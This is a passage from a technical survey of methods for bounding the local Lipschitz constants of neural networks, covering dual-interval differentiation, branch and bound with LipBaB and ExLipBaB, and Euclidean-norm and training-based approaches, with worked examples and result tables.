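The x terms cancel in the sum, so the bound is 2/1.5, or about 1.33, instead of 2. The calculation is longer, because the backward pass must continue from the derivatives through the network's own graph to the input.

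### Automatic differentiation on intervals

Another way to bound a Jacobian is to run ordinary automatic differentiation with sets in place of numbers. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, do this with dual numbers. A dual number a + bε consists of a value a and a derivative b, and ε is a symbol with ε² = 0. Multiplying two dual numbers,

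(a + bε)(c + dε) = ac + (ad + bc)ε,

applies the product rule automatically. A smooth function g turns a + bε into g(a) + g′(a)bε, which is the chain rule. To differentiate a program with respect to one input, we give that input the derivative 1 and all other inputs the derivative 0, then run the program once.

Laurel and colleagues replace the value part and the derivative part with intervals that bound a quantity and its derivative over the whole input region. For functions with kinks, such as the ReLU, minimum and maximum, the value intervals determine which branches are possible. If both are possible, the method takes the smallest interval containing the derivatives of both. The authors prove that the result contains the Clarke Jacobian at every point of the region.

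For the derivative with respect to x₁ in the example at radius 1, the inputs are x₁ = [−1, 1] + 1ε and x₂ = [−1, 1] + 0ε. The calculation proceeds as follows:

- r₁ = [−2, 2] + 1ε and r₂ = [1, 5] + 1ε;
- σ(r₁) = [0, 2] + [0, 1]ε, because the neuron can be off or on, while σ(r₂) = r₂;
- s₁ = [1, 7] + [1, 2]ε and s₂ = [−5, 1] + [0, 1]ε;
- f(x) = [1, 9] + [1, 4]ε.

The derivative with respect to x₁ lies in [1, 4]. A second run for x₂ gives [−5, 0], so the ∞-norm bound is 4 + 5 = 9. Fast-Lip finds the same limits when it starts at the input, and the dependency problem loosens both in the same way.

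| Method at radius 1 | First entry | Second entry | Bound in the ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual intervals | [1, 4] | [−5, 0] | 9 |
| Fast-Lip from the output | [0, 4] | [−4, 0] | 8 |
| RecurJac from the output, with the extra step | [0, 4] | [−4, 0] | 6 |
| Linear bounds on the Jacobian | [1, 3] | [−4, 0] | 6 |
| Exact | [1, 3] | [−4, 0] | 6 |

The advantage of dual intervals is generality. They cover any program built from arithmetic, smooth functions and branches, provided that the two sides of each branch agree where they meet. No algorithm can check this condition for every program, so the programmer has to ensure it. Laurel and colleagues use the generality to differentiate a network with respect to a change in the whole image, such as its rotation angle, haze or contrast. In their worked example, a contrast parameter α between 0 and 0.1 changes a pixel of brightness 0.95 to

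min(1, (0.95 − 0.5α)/(1 − α)).

The full formula also cuts off values below zero. Interval division bounds the derivative of the fraction by [0.4, 0.62]. The true range is about [0.45, 0.56], and the interval is wider because α occurs twice. The fraction can be above or below 1, so the minimum may have derivative 0, and the final interval is [0, 0.62].

The method needs one run per input variable. A rotation angle or a contrast parameter takes only one run, but the full Jacobian for a small colour photograph would take 3,072, although these can run in parallel. On a convolutional network with more than 62,000 neurons, DeepJ, the tool that implements the method, took a median of 15 seconds per image for haze or contrast and less than 1.4 minutes for rotation. Its local bounds were up to several orders of magnitude smaller than those from multiplying the network's global constant by the local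 constant of the image change. DeepJ can also account for floating-point rounding errors, which makes it 2.8 to 4.1 times slower but barely changes the bounds.

Later work replaced the intervals with sets that record when quantities depend on the same variables. *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses zonotopes, which write each quantity as a linear function of shared variables between −1 and 1, so that terms in the same variable can cancel. The resulting Lipschitz bounds were up to 11,850 times more precise than those of the best interval-based tool. *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Qian and colleagues, 2023) improved on the zonotope analysis by a factor of up to 2,750 on its largest convolutional network. The choice of sets can therefore matter far more than in the small example, where the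 bounds differ by a factor of at most 1.5.

### Current software

Users no longer have to build the second graph by hand. The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes Jacobian support in auto_LiRPA, a library that computes linear bounds for general computation graphs, and in α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines the library with branch and bound. The user writes the function as a PyTorch module and calls the JacobianOP operator wherever the formula needs a derivative. When computing bounds, auto_LiRPA replaces that operator with gradient nodes, one for each operation that the chain rule passes through. It then propagates linear bounds through the extended graph as it would for any other function.

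Because the Jacobian is an ordinary quantity in the graph, the user can combine it with others. The tutorial's main example multiplies the gradient of one network by the output of a system that another network controls, to prove that the system is stable. For a local Lipschitz constant in the ∞-norm, the module can return the largest row sum of the Jacobian's absolute values, since absolute value, sum and maximum are all supported operations. Convolution, matrix multiplication, softmax, ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and GELU are also supported.

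The solver takes a box as its input region, so it accepts ∞-norm balls directly. By default, it tightens the bounds with branch and bound for up to 360 seconds. Setting the maximum number of iterations to 1 skips branch and bound and returns the bounds from linear propagation alone. The solver can also return the linear functions of the input that bound the result from below and above.

One propagation pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation, according to Li and colleagues, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of smaller regions at once.

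## Branch and bound

The bounds so far cover every state of an undecided neuron at once. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases with less uncertainty, bounds each case, and uses the largest bound as the overall bound. It then splits the case with the largest bound and repeats until the overall bound is exact or tight enough, or time runs out.

### Why splitting tightens a bound

If the cases together cover the input region, every point where the network is differentiable belongs to at least one case, and the Jacobian's norm there is at most that case's bound. The largest of these bounds is therefore an upper bound on the Jacobian's norm at every such point. If the region is convex, it is also an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, even if the individual cases are not convex.

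Any of the earlier methods can bound the cases. Take intervals computed from the output, which give 8 for the example network at radius 1. As before, d is the derivative of the undecided neuron in layer 1 and t that of the undecided neuron in layer 2. Splitting on t gives two cases:

- If t = 0, the derivatives with respect to the two neurons of layer 1 are 1 and 1. The Jacobian's entries lie in [1, 2] and [−1, 0], so the bound is 3.
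- If t = 1, those derivatives are −1 and 3. The entries lie in [2, 3] and [−4, −3], so the bound is 7.

The bound for the region falls from 8 to 7 because t has only one value within each case and no longer causes a dependency problem.

The case t = 0 needs no further splitting because its bound of 3 is already below the bound for t = 1. Splitting the case t = 1 on d leaves the Jacobians (3, −3) and (2, −4), each with norm 6. The bound is now exact because it no longer combines entries from different Jacobians.

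| Cases | Bound for each case | Bound for the region |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 8 | 8 |
| t = 0; t = 1 | 3; 7 | 7 |
| t = 0; t = 1 and d = 0; t = 1 and d = 1 | 3; 6; 6 | 6 |

The order of the splits matters. Splitting on d first gives a bound of 6 for d = 0 but still 8 for d = 1, so the overall bound stays at 8 until a second split fixes t.

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe many verification methods as versions of this scheme that differ in which case they split next, how they split it, and how they bound the new cases. For a Lipschitz constant, the scheme also uses a lower bound, which can be the norm of any Jacobian that occurs in the region. It can drop any case whose upper bound is no larger than this lower bound.

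### Cutting the input or fixing a neuron

Branch and bound can split the problem by cutting the input box in two along one dimension, or by fixing an undecided neuron as on in one case and off in the other.

Cutting the input box is simpler than fixing neuron states. As Bunel and colleagues point out, it never produces a case that contains no inputs, and the narrower input limits can tighten the pre-activation bounds in every layer. Fixing a neuron's state does not tighten the bounds of earlier layers so easily. Cutting the box also works with any activation function, while fixing states suits piecewise linear ones such as the ReLU. For tanh and sigmoid, splitting at the neurons can improve the bounds but cannot make them exact, according to *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023).

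Cutting the box can produce too many cases. Halving every side gives 4 smaller boxes for a network with two inputs, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for one that takes the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) gives this exponential growth as the reason newer verifiers split on ReLU neurons instead. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) adds that a neuron usually depends on several inputs, so fixing its state restricts all of them at once. Neuron splitting is therefore the better choice unless the network has few inputs.

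For ReLU networks, input cutting has a second weakness, which appears even with two inputs. The first neuron of the example switches along the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0, which cuts parallel to the axes cannot follow. However small the boxes are, some box crosses the diagonal between (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1), where the second neuron of layer 2 is on. The Jacobian takes both values (3, −3) and (2, −4) in that box, so the box's entry-by-entry bound is at least 7, whereas two neuron splits were enough to reach 6.

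Smooth activations avoid this problem because their derivative ranges shrink with the box. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* computes integrals of a network's values and derivatives by repeatedly splitting the input boxes that contribute most to the gap between its lower and upper bounds. The paper proves that this gap shrinks geometrically and reports experiments in one and two dimensions. The method cannot drop any boxes because an integral depends on all of them, whereas a Lipschitz constant depends only on the worst one. A few boxes with loose bounds along a kink hardly affect an integral if their total volume is small, but a single such box can determine the bound on a Lipschitz constant.

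### LipBaB: exact constants from interval bounds

Bhowmick and colleagues' LipBaB splits on neurons and can compute the exact local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network in any p-norm. The other exact method is mixed-integer programming, which Jordan and Dimakis use for the 1-norm and ∞-norm.

LipBaB first bounds the pre-activations by symbolic propagation. It writes each neuron as a linear expression in the inputs, with a new variable for the output of every undecided neuron. Terms that share a variable can then cancel, which plain intervals do not allow.

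Each case consists of an activation pattern, which marks every neuron as on, off or undecided, and a list of linear inequalities that define the case's inputs. LipBaB always splits an undecided neuron in the earliest layer that has one. All neurons in earlier layers are fixed, so within the case this neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of the input. Requiring it to be negative or positive adds one linear inequality, so every case remains a convex polytope, a region with flat sides.

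Before accepting a new case, LipBaB uses linear programming to check that some input satisfies all the case's inequalities. It then goes through the undecided neurons in order, fixing each one whose pre-activation can have only one sign, and stops at the first neuron that can still be either on or off. If LipBaB later splits the case, it splits on that neuron, so both halves contain inputs.

The bound for each case is the norm of an interval product like Fast-Lip's, computed from the input. LipBaB stores the cases in a heap, a data structure that keeps the largest element on top, ordered by these bounds. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

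1. Take the case with the largest upper bound. That bound is the current upper bound for the whole region.
2. Stop if it is at most k times the current lower bound, where k is a factor chosen in advance.
3. Otherwise split the case, check which halves are reachable, bound them and put them in the heap.
4. If a new case has no undecided neurons, compute the norm of its single Jacobian, and raise the lower bound if this norm is larger.

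With k = 1, the algorithm stops only when the two bounds agree, so the result is exact. Stopping earlier still leaves a sound upper bound at the top of the heap. LipBaB can also compute the global Lipschitz constant if it starts with every neuron undecided and no limits on the input.

In the example at radius 1, the interval product from the input gives a bound of 9. LipBaB splits on d first because it is in the earlier layer, and both cases then have a bound of 6. This upper bound is already exact, but the lower bound is still zero because neither case is fully decided. Splitting one case on t produces a Jacobian of norm 6, and the algorithm stops.

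This takes five cases, counting the original problem. If the network has p linear pieces in the region, LipBaB creates at most 2p − 1 cases, which is seven for the four pieces in the example. Every split produces two reachable cases, so the cases form a binary tree in which each node has two children or none. The fully decided cases are the leaves, each corresponding to a different linear piece, and such a tree with p leaves has 2p − 1 nodes. LipBaB can still take a long time to run, because p can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

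Bhowmick and colleagues tested LipBaB on four small classifiers. One used the Iris flower dataset, with inputs between 0 and 1, and the other three used synthetic data, with inputs between 0 and 0.1. The table gives the ∞-norm results, with layer sizes listed from input to output.

| Layer sizes | First bound | Stopped at k = 2 | Stopped at k = 1.5 | Exact constant | Time for exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
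| 4, 5, 5, 3 | 14.7 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 0.06 s |
| 10, 15, 10, 3 | 25.2 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 | 0.27 s |
| 10, 20, 15, 10, 3 | 183.0 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 72.3 | 2.97 s |
| 10, 30, 30, 30, 3 | 272.4 | 63.0 | 55.3 | 39.1 | 60 s |

On the largest network, which has only 90 hidden neurons, the first bound takes 0.2 seconds to compute and is seven times the exact constant. After 19 seconds the bound is 63.0, which is 61 percent too high, and it reaches the exact constant after another 41 seconds. Results in the other norms are similar. In the 2-norm, the same network's bound falls from 139.8 to the exact 19.5 in 79 seconds.

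On the three smaller networks, the two stopping factors give the same value. This is probably because the lower bound stays at zero until LipBaB reaches a fully decided case, and the first such case often satisfies both conditions.

Whether the result is exact also depends on the linear programming solver. Bhowmick and colleagues use a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, so in rare cases it may accept a set of inequalities that no input satisfies. Including such a set can only raise the reported constant, which is still an upper bound but may exceed the true value.

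### Linear bounds and neuron scores

Shi and colleagues combine neuron splitting with their linear bounds on the Jacobian. Each case is a list of pre-activation intervals, one for every neuron. At each step, the method takes a batch of the cases with the largest bounds, splits one undecided neuron in each, and computes linear bounds for the new cases. It stops when nothing is left to split or when it reaches a time limit, which was 60 seconds in the experiments.

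To choose a neuron, the method estimates how much fixing it would tighten the bound. Suppose y is the derivative that passes back through the neuron's ReLU, with limits [a, b]. The score is

½(b − a)² × the coefficient of the neuron in the linear bound.

When the sign of y is unknown, ½(b − a)² is the area between the neuron's two sloped lines. Fixing the neuron closes this gap, and the coefficient measures how much the gap affects the final bound.

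The formula works poorly in the last hidden layer, where y is a fixed output weight. There a = b, so the score is zero even though the neuron's derivative can still be 0 or 1. In the example, the undecided neuron of layer 2 has score zero, but splitting it lowers the interval bound from 8 to 7. More generally, when the sign of y is known, the true area is ½|b² − a²|, which is at least as large as the formula's value.

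#### Unreachable activation patterns

The published description includes no check that a case is reachable. Splitting a neuron changes only that neuron's interval, so the method may keep combinations of neuron states that no input produces.

Including unreachable cases keeps the bound sound, because extra cases cannot lower the maximum, but it can prevent the bound from becoming exact. In the one-input example from the previous section, σ(x − 0.5) − σ(−x − 0.5), the two neurons are never on together. Splitting both without a reachability check still produces a case where both are on, with derivative 2, so the bound stays at 2 however long the method runs. LipBaB would find that no x satisfies both x > 0.5 and x < −0.5, discard the case and return 1.

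The experiments show signs of this effect. On the 3-layer synthetic network at radius 0.05, the method of Shi and colleagues finished in 13.5 seconds, well before its time limit, with a bound of 15.82, compared with the exact value of 15.71. On a network of depth 4 with 32 neurons per hidden layer, it finished in 15.9 seconds with a bound of 12.36, compared with the exact value of 12.32. If it stopped because nothing was left to split, unreachable patterns probably explain why its bounds remained above the exact values.

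#### The gap around zero

The method splits a neuron with pre-activation interval [l, u] into an off case, [l, −δ], and an on case, [δ, u], where δ is a tiny number such as 10⁻⁹. Inputs that put the pre-activation between −δ and δ appear to belong to neither case, which could make the bound unsound.

As described, the split is still sound. The norm calculation uses the neuron's interval only to determine whether its derivative is 0 or 1. An input inside the gap also gives a derivative of 0 or 1, except exactly at zero, and kinks do not affect the maximum norm. The other neurons' intervals still cover the whole original region. One of the two cases therefore includes the Jacobian at the omitted input.

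The conclusion would change if the method recomputed the other neurons' intervals from the split. A later neuron might be on only for inputs inside the gap, and the method would then wrongly treat it as always off in both cases. An implementation that tightens bounds this way should split at zero, into [l, 0] and [0, u], so that the two cases cover every input.

#### How much splitting gains

Shi and colleagues report bounds with and without splitting. The table gives ∞-norm results for five networks trained on synthetic data and two trained on MNIST digits, with the MNIST figures averaged over 100 test images. MLP means a fully connected network and CNN a convolutional one.

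| Network | Without splitting | With splitting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, depth 2, width 32 | 16.00 (2 s) | 15.42 (5 s) | 4% |
| MLP, depth 4, width 32 | 13.24 (9 s) | 12.36 (16 s) | 7% |
| MLP, depth 8, width 32 | 35.64 (22 s) | 30.32 (60 s) | 15% |
| MLP, 3 layers, width 128 | 35.66 (7 s) | 28.69 (60 s) | 20% |
| CNN, 16 filters per layer | 30.28 (7 s) | 28.6 (60 s) | 6% |
| MNIST MLP, 3 layers, width 20 | 688 (5 s) | 397 (52 s) | 42% |
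| MNIST CNN, 4 layers | 5,473 (8 s) | 5,459 (60 s) | 0.3% |

On the smallest networks, the initial bound is already nearly exact, so splitting can tighten it only slightly. The gain is largest on the MNIST MLP, which has only 40 hidden neurons but a loose initial bound. The MNIST CNN also starts with a loose bound for its size, but it has 8,972 hidden neurons, and a minute of splitting can fix only a few of them in any one case. Five networks of each kind, trained from different random starting weights, gave almost the same results. Average bounds fell from 734 to 423 for the MLP and from 4,896 to 4,879 for the CNN.

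Tighter bounds within each case can matter more than splitting, because each split removes only a small part of the slack in interval bounds. On the MNIST MLP, LipBaB's interval bounds reached 948 after 63 seconds, while the linear method reached 688 in 5 seconds without splitting. On the network of depth 8, LipBaB reached 964 after a minute, while linear bounds without splitting gave 36.

### Exact constants for other piecewise linear networks

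*ExLipBaB*, published in February 2026, extends LipBaB to any network made of continuous piecewise linear functions, such as leaky ReLU, max-pooling and GroupSort. GroupSort divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin. Sorting only rearranges values, so it preserves the length of a change to its input, which makes GroupSort useful in networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant.

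A ReLU neuron has two linear states, but other functions can have more. A max-pooling window has one state for each neuron that could be the largest. A group of sorted neurons has one state for each possible order, which gives 2 for MaxMin and 24 for groups of four. ExLipBaB splits a case into all the reachable states, again using linear inequalities in the input. It handles max-pooling directly, whereas RecurJac rewrites it as extra ReLU layers, but ExLipBaB's published experiments cover only ReLU and sorting networks.

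The Jacobian of sorting is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column, whereas the ReLU's is diagonal. If two neurons may or may not swap places, the interval enclosure has [0, 1] in all four positions of a 2 × 2 block. The enclosure therefore includes the block of four ones, which has 2-norm 2, although every permutation matrix has 2-norm 1. This can make the first bound for a sorting network very loose, and ExLipBaB then depends on splitting to tighten it.

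As a check, *ExLipBaB* reproduces the exact constants that LipBaB computed for its four ReLU networks to more than 10 decimal places. It then reports global constants in the 2-norm for networks trained on tabular datasets of abalone ages, wine quality and bicycle rentals. Here, "interval bound" means the first bound, before any splitting.

| Network | Activation | Product bound | Interval bound | Exact constant | Time for exact |
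|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (9, 16, 16, 1) | ReLU | 14.27 | 15.22 | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Abalone (9, 16, 16, 1) | MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.92 | 4.49 | 358 s |
| Wine (11, 12, 12, 1) | ReLU | 5.86 | 4.78 | 1.74 | 37 s |
| Wine (11, 12, 12, 1) | MaxMin | 3.78 | 11.09 | 2.79 | 2 s |
| Wine (11, 24, 24, 1) | MaxMin | 6.10 | 25.3 | 4.23 | 377 s |
| Bicycles (13, 20, 16, 8, 3) | ReLU | 30,848 | 20,846 | 10,802 | 10.9 hours |

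The interval bound is larger than the product bound on both MaxMin wine networks, and more than four times as large on the bigger one. Two further runs did not finish: the larger ReLU wine network after 12 hours and the MaxMin bicycle network after 24 hours. Running time depends on more than network size. The ReLU wine network with 24 hidden neurons took longer than the abalone network with 32, which *ExLipBaB* attributes to more linear pieces in the function learned from the wine data.

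Exact values can also be used to check other methods. In its most accurate setting, the semidefinite program LipSDP returned 1.30 for the small ReLU wine network and 5,895 for the ReLU bicycle network. These are below the exact constants, 1.74 and 10,802, so neither is a valid upper bound. On the wine network, a less accurate setting gave 1.84, which is 6 percent above the exact constant.

Restricting the input region makes the exact calculation much faster. For the larger MaxMin wine network, the constant and the running time both rise with the size of the box:

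| Range of each input | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| −1 to 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| Unlimited | 4.23 | 377 s |

The smallest box reduces the constant by about a fifth but the running time by a factor of more than 70. A small region intersects fewer linear pieces, which leaves fewer cases to examine.

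ExLipBaB can also start with a lower bound, obtained by computing the Jacobian's norm at sampled points. On the small ReLU wine network, sampling 5 million points took 2.7 seconds and gave a lower bound of 1.677, close to the exact constant of 1.74. The algorithm could then discard many cases immediately and needed far less memory, but it took just as many steps. With or without the lower bound, it always splits the case with the largest upper bound and must split every case whose bound is above the true constant, so the lower bound removes only cases that it would never have reached.

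Sampling worked less well on the larger MaxMin network, where it gave 1.629 when the exact value was 4.23, and it saved only one case. With 11 inputs, a grid of 5 million points has only about four values per input, so it can easily miss a small piece where the network is steep.

The published pseudocode can return an upper bound below the true Lipschitz constant. It keeps a new case only if the case's bound is strictly above the current lower bound, so it drops a fully decided case that sets a new lower bound. The returned upper bound is the maximum over only the remaining cases. Returning the larger of the final lower and upper bounds fixes the error.

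## Euclidean-norm bounds and training for small local constants

The entry-by-entry bounds of Fast-Lip, RecurJac and LipBaB discard the signs of the Jacobian's entries. This can loosen a bound in the 2-norm, the usual choice in control theory and signal processing, but not in the ∞-norm.

The matrix with rows (3, 4) and (4, −3) multiplies the Euclidean length of every vector by 5, because its rows are perpendicular and both have length 5. The matrix of absolute values, with rows (3, 4) and (4, 3), sends (1, 1) to (7, 7), which is 7 times as long. An entry-by-entry method therefore returns 7 instead of 5, even when given the exact Jacobian. In the ∞-norm, both matrices have norm 7, so taking absolute values does not loosen the bound.

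The bound loosens at the second output, where 4 − 3 becomes 4 + 3. A network with one output avoids this because the length of a single row does not depend on the signs of its entries. Combining entries from different points can still loosen the bound, which is why the example network's bound is at least 5 at radius 1 instead of 4.47.

When the intervals are narrow, a different last step avoids most of the loss. Let C contain the midpoints of the intervals and R their half-widths. By the triangle inequality, ‖J‖₂ ≤ ‖C‖₂ + ‖R‖₂. If each entry of the matrix above is known to within 0.1, this gives 5 + 0.2 = 5.2, compared with 7.2 from absolute values. The step helps little when the intervals are wide. For the example network at radius 1, the exact ranges [1, 3] and [−4, 0] give 5.06, slightly worse than the 5 from absolute values.

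### Deleting neurons with constant output

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, multiply the norms of the weight matrices, as the product bound does, but first make the matrices smaller. If a neuron's output is constant over the region, no change in the input can pass through it. Its row in Wᵢ and its column in Wᵢ₊₁ then have no effect on the Jacobian. Let Eᵢ be a diagonal matrix with 0 for each constant neuron of layer i and 1 for the others. Then

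‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖WₙEₙ₋₁‖ · ‖Eₙ₋₁Wₙ₋₁Eₙ₋₂‖ ⋯ ‖E₁W₁‖.

This holds because Dᵢ = EᵢDᵢEᵢ and Dᵢ has norm at most 1. Deleting rows or columns never increases a matrix's norm, so the resulting bound is never larger than the product bound.

In the example at radius 0.25, the second neuron of layer 2 is always off. Deleting it leaves the matrices (1), (1, 1) and W₁, with 2-norms 1, √2 and √2. Their product is 2, which is the exact local constant because the Jacobian equals (2, 0) somewhere in the region. Bounding the Jacobian entry by entry gives at best the length of (2, 1), about 2.24. At radius 1 no neuron is constant, and the bound returns to 4.47, which is also exact.

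With ordinary trained weights, the reduced product can still be loose for the same reason the product bound is. Always-on ReLU neurons also stay in the matrices, because their outputs vary even though their derivatives are constant.

To create more constant neurons, Huang and colleagues clip the activation at a threshold θ learned in training:

min(max(t, 0), θ).

Such a neuron is constant if its pre-activation stays below 0 or above θ. If the second neuron of the example's first layer had a threshold of 2, its pre-activation would stay above the threshold at radius 0.25, where it ranges over [2.5, 3.5], and the bound would fall from 2 to √2. The network's output would also stop depending on r₂ there, so the network has to be trained with clipping. An extra loss term encourages neurons to be constant near the training data.

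Earlier certified training often used a global Lipschitz bound. Huang and colleagues argue that a loose global bound constrains the network more than necessary and lowers its ordinary accuracy. In 2021 they added a local bound to existing training methods and improved on the best ordinary and certified accuracy of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

### Changes from one nominal input

Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, also multiply one factor per layer, but they define the local constant differently. They fix a nominal input x₀ and take the largest value of

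‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ / ‖x − x₀‖

over all x in the region. The constants discussed so far compare every pair of inputs.

A single ReLU shows the difference. Suppose its nominal pre-activation y₀ is negative and its upper limit u is positive. The ratio is then largest at u, where it equals u/(u − y₀). With y₀ = −1 and u = 1, the largest ratio is 1/2, although the ReLU has slope 1 between 0 and 1. If y₀ is positive, the largest ratio is 1.

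For a layer with weight matrix A, let R be the diagonal matrix of these ratios, and let D have zeros for the layer's inputs that are always zero. The layer's factor is ‖RAD‖. Multiplying this factor by the radius of the layer's input ball gives the radius of a ball that contains the layer's outputs, and this output ball gives the limits for the next layer.

In the example network at radius 1, the output rises with x₁ and falls with x₂ everywhere in the ball, so the largest change from the origin is at (1, −1), where the output is 7, compared with 3 at the origin. In the ∞-norm, the exact constant from the origin is 4, while the constant between all pairs is 6. If the output is a score difference, the first constant certifies a radius of 3/4 and the second only 1/2. But the smaller constant does not bound the change between every pair of inputs in the ball. Between (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1),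 for instance, the output rises by 3 over a distance of 0.5, a rate of 6.

A Lipschitz constant that only compares one fixed input with other points in the region is enough to certify a classifier's answer at that input. It does not guarantee that the model treats every pair of similar inputs similarly. It can also be smaller than the norm of the Jacobian at some point in the region, so it is not comparable with Jacobian bounds.

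Avant and Morgansen applied the method to AlexNet and VGG-16, image classifiers with roughly 60 million and 140 million weights. The radii it guaranteed were the largest known for networks of that size in 2021, and orders of magnitude larger than those from the global product bound.

### Carrying an ellipsoid through the layers

ECLipsE-Gen-Local, the method of Xu and Sivaranjani, preserves cancellation by bounding changes as vectors. Take two inputs in the region, and let Δv and Δh be the resulting changes in a neuron's pre-activation and output. If the neuron's derivative lies in [α, β], then Δh lies between αΔv and βΔv, so

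(Δh − αΔv)(Δh − βΔv) ≤ 0.

We multiply each neuron's inequality by a weight λ ≥ 0 and add the left-hand sides to ‖Δx‖². The total is at most ‖Δx‖², because every added term is zero or negative. If the weights make the total at least F‖Δf‖² for all possible changes, then ‖Δf‖ ≤ ‖Δx‖/√F, so 1/√F is a sound Lipschitz bound.

Finding the weights that give the largest F is a semidefinite program. LipSDP solves it for all layers at once, using each activation's global derivative range. Xu and Sivaranjani use a separate local range for each neuron and choose the weights one layer at a time. After layer i, they have a matrix Mᵢ such that

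Δhᵢᵀ Mᵢ Δhᵢ ≤ ‖Δx‖².

Geometrically, all input changes of length at most 1 produce hidden changes inside an ellipsoid. A box of separate limits would lose the information about which neurons change together. Each layer then takes three steps:

1. For a neuron with weight row w, the square root of w Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ wᵀ bounds the Lipschitz constant of its pre-activation.
2. This constant, the region's radius and the value at the centre give the pre-activation range, and hence the derivative range.
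3. A small semidefinite program chooses the layer's weights λ and produces Mᵢ.

The final bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WₙMₙ₋₁⁻¹Wₙᵀ.

For the example over the 2-norm ball of radius 0.25, the first neuron of layer 1 is undecided and the second is always on. The best weights give M₁ = I/2, so the ellipsoid is a circle of radius √2. This circle gives s₂ a Lipschitz constant of 2, so s₂ stays within 0.5 of its value at the center, −1. Its neuron is therefore always off, and the output changes exactly as s₁ does. The final bound is 2, which is the exact constant. At radius 1, the same steps give 4.47, which is also exact.

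#### Tightness and running time

The method has three variants. The accurate one chooses a separate λ for each neuron, the fast one a single λ for each layer, and the closed-form one replaces the semidefinite program with a formula. Xu and Sivaranjani compared them on a laptop, using random ReLU networks with 5 inputs, 2 outputs and a ball of radius 1. These are the 2-norm results for 40 neurons per hidden layer:

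| Method | 5 layers | 15 layers | 20 layers | 25 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 24.3 | 1,209 | 5,187 | 24,404 |
| LipSDP, global | 3.77 (7.4 s) | 3.91 (21 s) | 3.19 (51 s) | 2.11 (98 s) |
| Accurate variant | 4.57 (7.3 s) | 6.21 (25 s) | 0.17 (32 s) | 1.32 (44 s) |
| Fast variant | 5.43 (3.6 s) | 10.8 (13 s) | 9.75 (18 s) | 10.1 (23 s) |
| Closed-form variant | 7.89 (0.04 s) | 31.8 (0.18 s) | 42.8 (0.28 s) | 62.4 (0.33 s) |

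Although it uses local information, the accurate variant gave a higher bound than global LipSDP on 11 of the 20 small networks in the experiment. On the other nine, its bound was lower, sometimes by a factor of thousands. Narrower derivative ranges can never worsen the full program, so the excess on the 11 must come from choosing the weights one layer at a time.

The layer-by-layer approach has a clearer advantage on networks too deep for the full program. For a network with 70 layers of 120 neurons and ELU activations, which curve smoothly toward a constant for negative inputs, the accurate variant gave a bound of 4,764 in 24 minutes. LipSDP could finish only by splitting the network into 10-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds, which gave 32,328 in 27 minutes on three processor cores. The closed formula took 3.4 seconds but gave about 28 million.

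#### Approaching the Jacobian at the centre

Xu and Sivaranjani shrank the ball to see how closely their upper bounds approach the Jacobian's norm at the centre, which is a lower bound on the local constant. They used leaky ReLU networks with 128 neurons per layer.

| Radius | 5 layers, accurate | 5 layers, closed-form | 30 layers, accurate | 30 layers, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 23.0 | 1,804,000 | 2,201,000 |
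| 1 | 9.18 | 20.7 | 938,200 | 1,849,000 |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 15.2 | 84,710 | 660,300 |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 11.5 | 0.00903 | 67,540 |
| 1/125 | 0.304 | 10.9 | 0.00211 | 0.00693 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 10.3 | 0.00221 | 0.00284 |
| 1/3,125 | 0.235 | 10.3 | 0.00154 | 0.00154 |
| Jacobian norm at centre | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.00154 | 0.00154 |

The accurate and fast variants match the lower bound, so they are exact to the precision shown. Other local methods also become exact once every neuron is fixed, so the methods differ in how large the ball can be before the bound loosens.

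For the 30-layer network, the accurate bound falls by a factor of about 9 million between radius 1/5 and radius 1/25. Such drops probably occur because a smaller constant for one layer narrows the derivative ranges of the next, which makes the next constant smaller too, and this effect compounds over 30 layers. Choosing weights layer by layer also causes the slight rise from 0.00211 to 0.00221 as the ball shrinks.

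The closed formula stays far above the lower bound because it widens every nonnegative derivative range [α, β] to [0, β], which treats an always-on neuron as undecided. The published pseudocode skips any layer whose neurons are all fixed. That step should make the closed formula exact in tiny balls as well, so the reported runs presumably omitted it.

### Training for tighter local bounds

Jacobian regularization can make a network easier to bound by adding a training penalty on the norm of the Jacobian at the training inputs. Xu and Sivaranjani trained two MNIST networks with at least 98 percent accuracy, one with this penalty and one without. The penalized network had smaller local bounds at every radius tested, from 1/256 to 1/2, and attacks succeeded against it less often. Its local bounds certified an average radius 6.14 times as large as the product bound did. The penalty doesn't guarantee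 a small Jacobian between training points, so certification still requires a sound bound.

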